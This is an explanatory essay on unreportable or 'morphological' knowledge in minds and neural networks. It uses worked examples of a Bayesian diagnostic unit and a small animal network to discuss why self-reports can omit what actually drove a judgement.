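# Unreportable knowledge in cognitive systems and the faithfulness of self-reports

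## Using information without stating it

Unreportable knowledge is information that guides what a person or machine does but that the person or machine cannot state. A fluent speaker follows rules of grammar that she could not write down. An artificial neural network sorts photographs using millions of fixed numbers, none of which appears in its answer. In cases like these, the information may be held in the system's lasting organisation and affect what the system does without ever occurring as a thought, an internal signal or a sentence. The philosophers Terry Horgan, John Tienson, David Henderson and Matjaž Potrč call such information morphological content, and they argue that human minds cannot do without it. If they are right, a system's self-reports, its statements about its own states or about why it judged or acted as it did, may be incomplete, because part of what settled a judgement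 may never have been in a form that the system could notice or mention.

### A diagnosis by a single unit

Even a neural network with a single unit can use information without stating it. In an invented example, such a network sorts a clinic's patients into "ill" and "not ill". Its only input is 1 if the patient has tested positive for a certain disease, and 0 if nobody has tested the patient. The unit multiplies the input by a fixed number, its weight, and adds another fixed number, its bias, to get the net input. It then applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−net input)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is the probability that the patient is ill, and the network classifies the patient as "ill" if it exceeds one half.

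At this clinic, 1% of patients have the disease (the base rate). The test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 9% of healthy ones. The designer sets the bias to the logarithm of the prior odds, meaning the odds of illness before any test, which is ln(1/99) = −4.60. The weight expresses the strength of the test and is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A positive result is ten times as common among the ill as among the healthy, so the weight is ln 10 = 2.30. A positive test therefore brings the net input to −2.29 (calculated from unrounded values) and the probability of illness to about 9%, so the verdict is "not ill".

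A patient who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease, even though the test catches nine cases in ten. Of 10,000 patients, 100 are ill, and 90 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy patients, 891 also test positive. So only 90 of the 981 patients who test positive have the disease.

If a clinic where 30% of the patients are ill uses the same test, only the bias changes, to ln(30/70) = −0.85.

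| Base rate | Bias | Test | Net input | Probability of illness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | none | −4.60 | 1% | not ill |
| 1% | −4.60 | positive | −2.29 | 9% | not ill |
| 30% | −0.85 | none | −0.85 | 30% | not ill |
| 30% | −0.85 | positive | 1.46 | 81% | ill |

Two patients with the same positive result get opposite verdicts solely because the base rates differ. If fewer than one patient in eleven has the disease, one positive result cannot bring the probability above one half.

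A logistic unit with these settings computes exactly what Bayes' rule prescribes, as McClelland (2013) shows in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. The example uses logarithms because they turn this multiplication into addition, which such units already perform. The logistic function then converts the log odds back into a probability. Further tests would add further weights to the sum, as long as the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that among the ill, one test's result gives no information about another's, and likewise among the healthy. McClelland concedes that this assumption is unlikely to hold exactly.

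### Standing structure and passing states

The bias and the weight stay the same from one patient to the next. They make up the unit's standing structure, the part of a system's organisation that stays fixed while the system carries out a single task. The input, the net input and the output change with each patient. Philosophers call such passing states occurrent when they carry a content at a given moment, as a thought does while someone is having it. Machine-learning researchers use "weights" for the fixed numbers that training sets, including biases, and "activations" for the numbers the network computes afresh for each input.

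Information is explicit when a distinct state of the system stands for it and later processing can use that state. The test result is explicit in the unit because the input is 1 when the test is positive. The base rate is implicit because it shapes the output but no activation stands for it.

The output of 0.09 depends on the base rate, but the base rate cannot be recovered from the output alone. An untested patient at a clinic with a base rate of 9% would produce the same 0.09, and a later stage of processing that received only this number could not tell the two patients apart. In a different design, the bias is zero and a second input line delivers −4.60 as an activation, with a weight of 1. The sums and verdicts are the same, but the base rate is now explicit, because another part of the machine could pick up that signal, compare it with last year's figure or print it. Nobody could find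 out from the verdicts alone which design was in use.

In the first row of the table, however, there is no test, and the unit outputs the base rate itself, 1%. A suitable question can thus produce an activation that represents the base rate, which stays implicit whenever the unit deals with a tested patient. "Implicit" describes how a system uses a piece of information on a given occasion. It does not mean that the information could never be made explicit.

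Reading the information off the standing structure is harder than the example has suggested so far. Suppose 0 stands for a negative test instead of a missing one. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant's *Bayesian models and neural networks* gives the settings that keep such a unit consistent with Bayes' rule. They differ from the earlier ones because a negative result is itself evidence, which the bias now has to include. With the clinic's numbers, the bias becomes −6.80 and the weight 4.51. A positive test still yields 9%, and a negative one yields about 0.1%. But anyone who took this bias for the log of the prior odds would conclude that one patient in nine hundred is ill, when the true figure is one in a hundred. The unit still uses the base rate, but the bias combines it with facts about the test in a single number.

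No one has to put this information there. Griffiths and colleagues describe the usual training method, gradient descent, which compares the network's output with the correct answer and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Run for long enough on the records of tested patients, gradient descent would bring the invented unit's values close to −6.80 and 4.51, although none of the records includes how common the disease is.

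Information in this form is quick to use but slow to change. If an epidemic breaks out near the first clinic, someone has to reset the unit's bias or retrain it, because the unit can't use a written notice. McClelland makes the same point about human perception. A reader who recognises words partly by how common they are may keep doing so even when an experimenter has chosen the words without regard to frequency. If the knowledge is stored in the connections between neurons, the reader may not be able to change it on request. McClelland also notes that people often neglect base rates when given the probabilities explicitly. A person could use base rates when reading but neglect them in a word problem.

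Some evidence ties this to learning. Griffiths and colleagues cite experiments in which people reason better about probabilities they find believable. They describe a very small network, with two units between input and output, that shows the same pattern after training on a particular range of problems. Its weights reflect those problems, and it does worse on unfamiliar ones. Griffiths and colleagues think the human finding refutes the idea that the brain has a general-purpose inference engine, but that seems too strong. The network shows one way the pattern could arise, but it could also arise if people have a general-purpose engine and use it carelessly when the numbers seem silly to them.

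### What "I went by the test" leaves out

Suppose an engineer adds a part that prints a reason for each verdict and can read only the unit's activations. For a patient with a positive test at the 1% clinic, the activations are 1 at the input and 0.09 at the output. The obvious reason to print is "I went by the test".

The printed reason is a poor self-report because it omits the low base rate, which kept the probability of illness below one half. The test counted in favour of illness, but the verdict was "not ill", as it would have been without the test.

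The same printed reason explains more at the 30% clinic, where an untested patient gets "not ill" and the positive result changes the verdict. But it still doesn't explain why a single positive test was enough. The inputs and printed reasons are identical at both clinics, yet the verdicts are opposite.

To improve the machine's reports, the engineer could give the printing part access to the bias, or let it run the unit on an imaginary untested patient and read off the 1%. It could then print that the disease is rare at this clinic. But the engineer could also store the sentence "the disease is rare here" and have the machine print it after every negative verdict. The sentence would be true and would name the deciding factor, but it would have no connection to what happened in the unit. A self-report is faithful if it cites what produced the judgement or action. Whether a stored sentence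 that happens to be right counts as faithful depends on the criteria for faithfulness.

People, too, often use information they cannot state. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, observes that we can pick out a known face among a million but usually cannot tell how we do it. A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or may be quite mistaken about it. Polanyi gives the rule, which is to steer, for a given angle of imbalance, into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle. Learning this rule by heart does not help anyone ride, because riding requires the information in another form.

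Polanyi also describes an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when a shock syllable appeared, but when questioned they could not identify those syllables. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for several years but, according to Polanyi, confirmed it in 1960.

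The fact that a person cannot report a piece of information does not show that it stayed in her standing structure. Lazarus and McCleary's subjects may have formed an explicit but unconscious representation that the syllable was one of the bad ones, and this representation may then have triggered the expectation. Or altered connections may have led directly from the sight of the syllable to the expectation, much as the bias acts in the unit. In either case, the subjects would have behaved the same way and been equally unable to report the information.

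We need to know when a system uses information that never becomes explicit, and what that implies for the explanations the system gives of itself. The first question is trivial for the unit, because its designer decided where to put the base rate, but answering it for a brain or a network with billions of weights takes argument and experiment. The answer to the second depends partly on the answer to the first. Horgan and Potrč, in *Attention, Morphological Content and Epistemic Justification*, reason that if information does not become explicit while a person forms a belief, the person cannot attend to it at that time. If so, looking inward more carefully would not reveal it as another item to report. They add that the information still subtly influences the character of conscious experience, which would give a person more to base a report on than the printing part has.

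### Origins of the idea

Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. He held that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, since even an explicit rule is useful only to someone who tacitly understands and applies it. A year earlier, the linguist Noam Chomsky had claimed in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* that every speaker has internalised a grammar of her language. She may be unaware of its rules, or even unable to become aware of them, and what she says about her own knowledge of the language may be wrong. Chomsky was explicit that a grammar in his sense describes what the speaker knows, whatever she may report, and not how she produces or understands a sentence. The connectionist models of the 1980s offered a mechanism in the form of networks of simple units whose knowledge consists in the strengths of their connections. Such a network does not store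 copies of patterns. It keeps the connection strengths that let it produce a pattern again, and using the knowledge is the same thing as running the network. In the model of letter perception that McClelland built with David Rumelhart, for instance, the connections embody knowledge of how words are spelt, and this knowledge affects which letters the network identifies. In the 1990s, Horgan and Tienson drew on connectionism to ask whether a mind might hold much of its background knowledge in this way. In a talk summary published by the Collège de France (2012), Horgan calls the account of justified belief that he and Henderson built on this idea "iceberg epistemology", because much of what supports a belief lies below the surface.

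## What morphological content is

Horgan defines morphological content as background information that bears holistically on whether a belief is justified and is implicit in the believer's standing structure. The believer does not represent this information explicitly while forming the belief, but it is part of the causal explanation for the belief.

An invented case helps show what each of these four separate conditions excludes. Ana comes home, sees her neighbour's car in his drive and immediately believes that he is in. She knows that he goes everywhere by car, owns only this one and nobody else drives it, but none of this crosses her mind.

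### The four conditions

Information bears on the justification of Ana's belief only if it is evidence for or against that belief. This excludes mere causes of belief, such as a wish for company. The word "holistically" adds that an item's force as evidence must depend on what else she knows. Because Ana knows that her neighbour goes everywhere by car, his parked car is good evidence that he is in. If she also knew that he had broken his wrist last week, both the parked car and his usual habits would be very weak evidence that he is in.

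The information must also be implicit in her standing structure. A copy of his work rota on her fridge does not qualify, because it is outside her head. A remark she heard a moment ago and is still keeping in mind does not qualify either, because only a passing state carries it.

If Ana recalls that he goes everywhere by car and reasons from that, the fact is explicit on that occasion, so it fails the requirement that nothing represent the information explicitly while the belief forms. Under Horgan's wording, unconscious recall also fails if it produces a distinct state that later processing uses. *The Supervenient Causal Efficacy of Chromatically Illuminated Conscious Experience* (Henderson, Horgan and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker wording, requiring only that no conscious occurrent state represent the background information, which unconscious recall would satisfy. Only the stronger wording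 distinguishes the two possible explanations of Lazarus and McCleary's shock experiment, an unconscious representation and altered connections, so it is the better one to use.

Finally, the information has to help explain why the belief formed. Suppose Ana believes that her neighbour is in because she hears him singing through the wall. What she knows about the car would still support her belief, but it played no part in forming it. Philosophers call a belief propositionally justified if the person has good grounds for it, and doxastically justified if she also holds it because of those grounds. A rough test is to ask whether Ana would have formed the belief without the information, though she might have reached the same belief in another way.

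Information can help to cause a belief even when nothing represents it at the time. In a conventional computer program, a stored fact usually has its effects when the program fetches it and applies a rule to it. The clinic's one-unit network, by contrast, uses the base rate without fetching it. Horgan goes much further, arguing from a puzzle called the frame problem that competent human belief formation relies extensively on information of this kind.

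### Morphological beliefs

Philosophers usually divide beliefs into occurrent and dispositional ones. Potrč (2015), in *Dispositional Beliefs*, gives the example of squirrels. Most of the time people aren't thinking about squirrels, but their beliefs about squirrels come to mind when the topic comes up in conversation. Until then the beliefs are dispositional, much as sugar is soluble even while it is dry.

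Horgan and Potrč think this division leaves something out. In their view, when a person's standing structure embodies a piece of information, she often thereby believes it. They call such a belief morphological because processing automatically takes account of it without its becoming occurrent. The same belief can take all three forms at different times. When Ana sees the car, her belief that her neighbour goes everywhere by car is morphological. If someone asks her how he gets about, the belief becomes occurrent. Her readiness to answer is the dispositional belief, and she has it whether or not anyone asks.

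A belief is dispositional because of what would happen if something prompted it, and morphological because of what it is doing now. A student may be ready to state a rule of probability in an exam but not use it when she bets. A doctor's judgement may depend on a regularity in her past cases that no question would lead her to state. It is less clear that the doctor *believes* in the regularity. If believing something includes being ready to assent to it, she merely has information that affects her judgement. Horgan and Potrč do not rely much on the word "belief", and at one point they write of "beliefish" items to leave the question open. For self-reports, the label matters less than the fact that the doctor's judgement can depend on something she is not ready to state.

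### Points on a landscape

To explain how information could work in this way, Horgan and Tienson reworked a scheme by the vision scientist David Marr. Marr described an intelligent system at three levels, from top to bottom: the function it performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical material that carries out the algorithm. For example, a pocket calculator adds (the function) by working through the digits and carrying (the algorithm), using transistors (the physical material).

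Horgan and Tienson (1994), in *A nonclassical framework for cognitive science*, make the scheme more general. Their top level consists of transitions from one cognitive state to another, and their middle level is any mathematical design that yields those transitions. An algorithm is one such design, and a dynamical system is another. Dietrich, in *Dynamic Systems and Paradise Regained, or How to avoid being a calculator*, defines a dynamical system as a set of quantities whose rates of change depend on one another. The standard example is the governor on James Watt's steam engine. Two balls spin with the engine and rise as it speeds up. This closes a valve, which cuts the steam and slows the engine, and the balls drop again. Equations describe this process completely, and they contain no step that applies a rule about speed.

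If each quantity in a dynamical system is one dimension of a space, the system's state at any moment is a point in that space, and its behaviour over time is a path. A network of a thousand units has a thousand activations, so its state is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Horgan and Tienson's 1996 book *Connectionism and the Philosophy of Psychology*, which sets out the view at length, treats the mind as a dynamical system that a neural network realises. On this view, a total cognitive state, meaning everything a person is thinking and perceiving at a moment, corresponds to one point. The weights determine where the point moves next. We can picture them as the shape of a landscape on which the point always moves downhill until it comes to rest in a valley. Potrč, in *Extending our View of Cognition*, identifies morphological content with this landscape, which changes as the system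 learns, much more slowly than the point moves.

In *Cognition needs syntax but not rules* (2006), Horgan and Tienson argue that people need structured, sentence-like states to cope with unforeseeable surroundings, but they reject the idea that exceptionless rules govern the passage from one such state to the next. Someone who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge will go to the kitchen, unless, as Potrč adds, someone he would rather not meet is there. No list of such exceptions would be complete. Horgan and Tienson instead describe cognitive forces that cooperate or compete, like the slopes of a landscape.

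Dietrich dismisses "cognitive force" as a thin metaphor that Horgan and Tienson hope to explain later. He complains that nobody had built a working model of any aspect of cognition this way, and that all the connectionist models they appeal to are computational. He also denies that the classical approach needs exceptionless rules, since one branch of it studies reasoning that allows for exceptions. These are fair points against the claim that minds are not computers. Networks that keep their knowledge in weights have since learned to hold conversations and write software, but they run as programs on ordinary computers, as Dietrich would have expected. These objections don't undermine the notion of morphological content, because it requires only that information in a system's standing structure shape what happens without becoming explicit, and a program can simulate a network that meets this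 requirement.

### Four animals in six connections

An invented network of four units shows how one landscape can embody several things at once. The units stand for "has feathers", "flies", "swims" and "has fur". Each unit is at +1 for yes, −1 for no or 0 for unknown. A connection joins each pair of units, and all six connections start with a strength of zero.

When the network learns an animal, the connection between two units goes up by 1 if they have the same value for that animal and down by 1 if they have opposite values. The designer shows it a robin (feathers, flies, no swimming, no fur) and a penguin (feathers, no flying, swims, no fur).

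| Connection | Change from robin | Change from penguin | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| feathers–flies | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| feathers–swims | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| feathers–fur | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| flies–swims | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| flies–fur | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| swims–fur | +1 | −1 | 0 |

To use the network, one sets some units and lets the others settle. Each of these multiplies the value of every other unit by the strength of the connection between them and adds up the results. It goes to +1 if the sum is positive and to −1 if it is negative. Suppose an observer has seen only that an animal has feathers and flies. The swimming unit receives −2 from the flying unit, and the fur unit receives −2 from the feathers unit. Both go to −1, which completes the pattern for a robin. If the observer has instead seen that the animal has feathers and does not fly, the same connections complete the pattern for a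 penguin.

The height of the landscape at any state is the sum of six products, one for each pair of units, with the sign reversed. Each product multiplies the pair's two values by the strength of their connection. Here the height is 2 × feathers × fur + 2 × flies × swims. It is 0 when only feathers and flying are filled in, and −4 at both the complete robin and the complete penguin. Both birds are at the bottoms of valleys, and the network moves downhill from a partial description to a complete one.

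All six connections changed when the network learned the robin, and all six changed again when it learned the penguin, so each connection's strength is the sum of two contributions. Four of the strengths are zero because their two contributions cancelled out. This is how one set of numbers can embody many items of information, and why no single item can be located in one part of the set.

Learning reshapes the whole landscape. A duck has feathers, flies and swims, but the network cannot yet settle on that combination. The pattern starts at height 0 and slides to the robin or the penguin, depending on which unit changes first. If the designer now teaches the network the duck by the same rule, all six strengths change, and the duck becomes a valley of its own at −6. But a full description of a robin is no longer stable, because the swimming unit switches on and turns it into a duck. Four units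 are too few to hold all three birds. Larger networks have more room, though a new lesson can still disturb old knowledge in them.

The landscape has a height here because each connection works equally in both directions. In many networks, and in the brain, connections run one way, and there may be no quantity that always falls. In that case, "landscape" is just a name for the overall pattern of movement.

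The animal network also helps with a difficulty in Potrč's account. In *Dispositional Beliefs* he treats dispositional beliefs as points of attraction on the landscape, and morphological content as the entire landscape, including everything a person knows. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that morphological beliefs are a third kind beside occurrent and dispositional ones. One way to do so is to treat dispositional beliefs as the landscape's valley floors and morphological beliefs as its slopes. The network's readiness to settle on "robin" when suitably prompted is dispositional. The information that feathered animals have no fur is morphological, since it directs the network's movement although no unit stands for that generalisation and no resting place consists in it. The same six connections are responsible for both. On this reading, dispositional and morphological belief are different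 roles of one standing structure and don't need separate stores.

### A joke and an accent

In *Illuminating Reasons*, a proposal for a book on moral experience, Horgan and Timmons use getting a joke as their main example. A familiar joke goes, "My neighbour hammered on my door at three in the morning, but luckily I was still up, practising the trumpet."

To find this joke funny, a listener has to know that most people are asleep at three in the morning, that trumpets are loud, that sound carries through walls and that people hammer on doors when they are angry. She also has to see that the man says "luckily" because he thinks his neighbour might have woken *him*. She puts all this together in about the time it takes to hear the last word. She does not run through the facts, but Horgan and Timmons point out that she is not left wondering why she laughed.

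The joke also involves the belief that the neighbour came to complain about the noise. The background supports this belief holistically. If the listener knows that the neighbour is deaf, the loudness of trumpets no longer explains his visit, and the joke fails or becomes a different one. On the landscape account, the last word puts the listener's state at a point from which the slopes lead quickly to the right interpretation. Everything she knows about night, noise and neighbours helped shape those slopes. Potrč (2020) similarly describes a total cognitive state as a dimensionless point that gets its richness of meaning from the landscape around it.

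Horgan and Timmons suggest checking that the background is present by asking the listener about it, for example why the neighbour was awake and whether he was pleased. Anyone who got the joke can answer at once. These answers are good evidence that she has the information and can use it, but weaker evidence that it stayed implicit while she was listening. Her brain may have formed a quick series of explicit but unconscious representations, or she may have worked out some of the answers only when asked. Horgan and Timmons hold that the background affects her conscious experience even when it is implicit, an effect they call chromatic illumination. But a subtle effect on experience would not show in what form her brain used the information.

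The same thing happens in perception. Potrč observes that we follow people with thick foreign accents fairly easily, although the sounds that reach us are garbled. A speaker might pronounce "ship" and "sheep" alike and say that the farmer was shearing one. The hearer can't tell from the vowel alone which word is meant, but she knows that farmers shear sheep and that nobody shears a ship, so she simply hears "sheep". If the speaker had said that a captain went aboard one, she would have heard the same sound as "ship". Potrč also gives a visual case, in which we see a pair of ears in a field and at once see a rabbit. He infers that animals probably use background information in this way too, since doing so does not depend on language.

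A listener often finds an accent easier to understand after a few minutes. If her connections change that fast, her standing structure is fixed only relative to the time it takes to understand a sentence. Or a temporary state may hold information about how the speaker talks, in which case that part of her knowledge is not morphological. We cannot tell which explanation is right from how easily she understands him.

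### How the clinic's unit measures up

The diagnostic unit in the earlier example meets most of Horgan's conditions. For a tested patient, the base rate stays implicit in the bias and helps determine the diagnosis. For an untested patient, the base rate becomes explicit, so it does not count as morphological then.

The unit has no beliefs to justify, but even if we treat its verdicts as beliefs, it fails on holism. The base rate affects the verdict, as evidence should, but it adds the same amount to the net input for every patient, whatever the test result. Ana's knowledge of her neighbour's habits is different, because a broken wrist removes its evidential force. To imitate her, the unit would need a way for one piece of information to change how much another counts, which a plain sum does not provide.

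The base rate is also stored in a single number, whereas the information about the robin is spread over six connections. This difference is separate from holism, because information can be spread out without being used holistically. In the animal network, flying counts against swimming by the same amount whether the animal has feathers or fur. Holistic use requires further units between input and output that can respond to combinations of inputs, so that the effect of one input can vary with the others.

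### What fixes the content?

Six connection strengths determine how the animal network behaves, but it is less clear that they determine what information it embodies. The designer showed it only a robin and a penguin, but its landscape has two more valleys, also at −4. One is for an animal that has fur and swims but has no feathers and doesn't fly, like an otter. The other is for a bat, which has fur and flies. Training the network on an otter and a bat would have produced the same six strengths, because reversing all four values of an animal leaves the product of any two unchanged. The network's behavior is therefore the same whether we describe the landscape as embodying information about robins and penguins, information about otters and bats, or two general rules, that feathers exclude fur and that flying excludes swimming.

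Explicit representations also face a version of this problem. Keijzer (2002), in *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition*, notes that nobody has satisfactorily explained how brain states get their meaning, given that nobody inside the brain uses them as symbols. But an explicit representation is at least a separate state, so an investigator can study its causes and effects. The information that feathered animals have no fur has no state of its own. Keijzer concludes that the inner states in dynamical accounts differ so much from traditional representations that they need another name.

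His own discussion contains the start of a reply. He describes a robot that moves about on a table with no sensor for the edge. Underneath it, two small wheels turn against a piece of sandpaper cut to the shape of the table. The robot's main wheels drive the small ones, so that their position on the paper always matches the robot's position on the table. When a small wheel meets a ridge at the end of the paper, it closes a circuit and an alarm rings. The small wheels' position is a passing state, while the ridge is standing structure. Once we grant that the wheels' position stands for the robot's position, there is little doubt that the ridge embodies the edge of the table, because it makes the alarm ring in the right place.

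The same reasoning applies to a landscape. If the passing states have definite contents, the standing structure embodies a piece of information when it moves the system between those states in ways that would be appropriate if the information were true. By this criterion, the animal network embodies both general rules. The only information it embodies about robins is that they are among the combinations the rules allow. The reply does not explain how the passing states got their contents, but everyone who believes in representations must explain that.

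For people, Horgan and Timmons's questions narrow down the content further. The listener who laughed at the trumpet joke can say that the neighbour had been asleep and that the noise had woken him, and her answers express definite contents. If she would also have stopped laughing on learning that he was deaf, we have good reason to credit the standing structure behind her laughter with information about noise, and not merely with a disposition to laugh at trumpets. Horgan and Potrč cannot also appeal to how she learned these things, because they hold that the content is "narrow", meaning that two people with the same experience share it whatever their histories. The animal network gives a separate reason for caution about histories, since different lessons led to the same six numbers.

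When a person cannot answer questions of this kind, an investigator has to vary the circumstances and see which judgements change. The results can show that a judgement depended on how common a disease is, even if they fit several descriptions of the information in the person's head and nobody can say which is exactly right.

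## How it differs from tacit rules, skills and stored memories

Psychologists usually call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words and implicit if they cannot, a rule Kirsh (2009) states in *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit*. By this rule, Ana's knowledge that her neighbour goes everywhere by car is explicit, because she can state it when asked. But when she sees his car and immediately believes he is home, the same knowledge meets all four conditions for morphological content: it bears holistically on the belief, belongs to her standing structure, stays implicit and helps to cause the belief. Conversely, a person may be unable to state something that a passing state of her brain represents explicitly.

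Other notions of tacit knowledge also overlap only partly with morphological content, mostly because the people who introduced them cared more about consciousness or skill than about the form the information takes.

### Skilled performance

For Polanyi, tacit knowing means attending from one thing to another. A man hammering a nail feels the handle against his palm, but he attends from that feeling to the nail. The feeling is a passing state, so it is not morphological content. Polanyi even allowed that someone could know a thing tacitly when she could state all of it, for instance because she had just read it. Such knowledge also fails the standing-structure condition. Recognising a face may well depend on lasting connections, but Polanyi's account concerns what a person attends to and doesn't specify what form the information takes in her brain.

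Skills raise a similar difficulty. The blog essay *tacit knowledge* (2020) retells two well-known cases. Expert chick sexers sort newly hatched chicks into male and female with 98% accuracy. The theory behind their method is simple, but the knack of seeing the difference is elusive. Polynesian navigators could take small outrigger canoes across two or three hundred miles of open sea in almost any weather, even when slightly drunk. They took years to learn this, could do it only in familiar waters and winds, and could not explain it on land.

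A navigator needs a lasting sensitivity to swell and wind, which could be morphological. He also needs a sense of where the canoe is, which changes by the hour and so belongs to his passing states. Much of a skill also produces movement instead of belief. A cyclist's way of steering, for example, is not evidence for anything she believes. The chick sexer does form a belief, but hardly anything else she knows affects whether a given chick looks male to her. Her skill may therefore not meet the holism condition, even if it meets the other three.

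### Causes of belief that are not beliefs

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls a state subdoxastic if it helps produce beliefs but is not itself a belief. One of his examples comes from the vision scientist Béla Julesz, who showed people two identical patterns of random dots, one to each eye. They saw a flat surface. When he shifted a patch of dots sideways in one pattern, the patch seemed to stand in front of or behind the rest. The visual system must have registered the shift, since random dots contain no other clue to depth, but the subjects could not say why the patch looked nearer or farther.

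Stich thinks two features separate beliefs from such states. People normally have conscious access to their beliefs, and their beliefs can combine with almost any others to yield new ones. He illustrates the second feature with a rule of grammar, r, that a speaker's brain stores without her knowing it. Suppose she comes to believe that if r is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believed r, she would probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Merely having r stored in her language system does not lead her to that conclusion, although the rule helps her understand every sentence she hears.

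A state could have one of the two features without the other. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a later essay with the same title as Stich's, describes a hypothetical person who would judge a principle of syntax true if asked, and who believes that if it is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but who is not disposed to conclude that he is mistaken. We would probably say that she believes the principle and is being obtuse. If so, conscious access matters more to our idea of belief than Stich's pairing suggests.

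Subdoxastic states need not be morphological. In the dot experiment, the state that registers the shift comes and goes with the picture, and Stich supposes that it represents the shift. Stored grammar is a better candidate for morphological content because it lasts. Stich mentions a mechanism that represents each rule separately and tries to derive every sentence from the rules, but he considers it wildly implausible. Even if grammar is implicit, it is not holistic in Horgan's sense, because nothing Ana learns about her neighbour's wrist will change whether a sentence sounds grammatical to her. What she knows about his car, however, can affect her beliefs about whether he is in, whether he could drive her to the station and whether he was at the scene of an accident. Morphological content can affect a wide range of beliefs, unlike subdoxastic states, which are isolated, but Ana still has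 to bring the fact about the car to mind before she can use it as a premise in an argument.

Another of Stich's cases complicates the use of questions to find out what somebody knew. The psychologist Eckhard Hess showed men two photographs of the same girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but could not say why. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. Stich suggests that such a question would make a man form a new belief, whereas someone asked for her mother's maiden name only recalls a belief she already has. Horgan and Timmons treat a listener's ready answers about a joke as a sign that she had the background information all along. Stich's contrast suggests also checking whether that information could combine with her other beliefs before anyone asked.

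### Stored memories and inexplicit information

Information can be part of a system's standing structure without being implicit. A database may hold the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" for years, but the entry is explicit because it is a distinct state that the program can look up. Human memories may be stored differently, in connections between neurons. But when someone recalls her mother's maiden name to fill in a form, the name becomes occurrent, so it is not morphological on that occasion. While she isn't using it at all, it causes nothing and so fails the causal condition.

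In *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983), Daniel Dennett divides information in a system into explicit, implicit and tacit. Information is explicit if some physical structure in the system expresses it and the system can read that structure. It is implicit if it follows logically from what is explicit, whether or not the system ever draws the conclusion. It is tacit if it is know-how built into the system, as when a pocket calculator's circuits add correctly without consulting a list of sums. Dennett's "implicit" is quite different from Horgan's, because a consequence has no effect on the system until it is drawn, and then it is explicit. Morphological content falls under Dennett's "tacit", which is a much broader category because it requires neither holism nor any bearing on belief.

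In *Inexplicit Information* (1986), Robert Cummins discusses Dennett's example of a programmer who says a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. Nothing in the program expresses that goal, but Cummins argues that the information can still be in the system and help explain how it plays.

He also points out that inexplicit information can be in places other than the lasting design. A fault-finding program might reach its tenth step only if the fuse is sound, so being at that step carries this information although no symbol records it. This information is inexplicit but not morphological, because the step a program has reached is a passing state. The information may also lie partly outside the system. The directions "second left, third house on the right" lead to a friend's house only in the right town, and they contain no description of where the house is.

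These distinctions all assume that we can tell when information is explicit. Kirsh's earlier paper *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) proposed that, roughly, information is explicit if the system can access it in a fixed amount of time, however large the representation is. Whether information is explicit therefore depends on the notation and on what the system can do with it. In decimal notation, we can tell whether a number is even by looking at its last digit, but to find out whether it is divisible by three we can add up its digits, which takes longer for longer numbers. In base three the situation is reversed. The number 111 becomes 11010, whose final zero shows that it is divisible by three, but we have to add up the digits to find out that it is odd.

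However, speed alone is the wrong test of explicitness for the clinic's unit. The unit accounts for the base rate in a single addition, so a test based on speed would count the base rate as explicit even though no other part of the machine can access it. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) sets out an intermediate position that includes a requirement on structure and treats explicitness as a matter of degree. A similar position is needed here, in which the base rate must first have a state of its own and then becomes more explicit as more processes can use that state.

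### A hundred sentences

If someone cannot state a rule, it may be unclear what makes it her rule, because many different sets of rules fit everything she says. The philosopher W. V. Quine put this objection to Chomsky in 1970. Gareth Evans replied in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) with a tiny language of ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O. Each of its hundred sentences is a name followed by a predicate. The name a stands for John and b for Harry, while F means "is bald" and G means "is happy", so aF means that John is bald and bG means that Harry is happy.

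One speaker has a separate rule for each of the hundred sentences, as if she had memorised a phrase book. Another has twenty-one rules, one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining them. Both understand every sentence, and no translation test would distinguish them.

The two speakers would differ in how they learn. Suppose a teacher adds a new name, z, and explains that zF means "Mary is bald". The speaker with word rules then understands all ten sentences about Mary, whereas the phrase-book speaker understands only that one. The difference is larger for beginners. The ten sentences aF, bG, cH and so on up to jO contain every word once. A learner who can work out which part of each meaning belongs to which word will understand the other ninety sentences after hearing these ten, whereas a phrase-book learner has to be taught all hundred separately.

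Brain damage would also affect the speakers differently. If the speaker with word rules forgets what a stands for, she loses all ten sentences that contain it. If she also forgets F, she loses nineteen in all, because aF is in both groups. The phrase-book speaker could lose any one sentence and keep the other ninety-nine.

Martin Davies turned these patterns into a requirement on causal structure. A speaker tacitly knows a rule that covers several sentences only if a single state or mechanism inside her helps to produce her understanding of all of them. In *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory* (1987), he considers another speaker with just twenty rules, whose rule for each predicate includes how to combine it with a name. The paper's subtitle, *Can a Five Per Cent Difference Matter?*, refers to the one missing rule.

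Davies argued that the difference between having twenty rules and twenty-one can matter when speakers revise what they know. If people began using these sentences about the past, aF would mean that John was bald. A speaker with twenty-one rules who learned this from one example could change her rule for combining words and so reinterpret all hundred sentences. The speaker with twenty rules would change her rule for F and reinterpret only the ten sentences that contain it.

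Knowledge can meet Davies's requirement without being morphological. A speaker who looked up twenty-one sentences in an inner handbook would show the same patterns of learning and loss, even though she would represent every rule explicitly. The requirement does show how finely we may divide the information in a standing structure.

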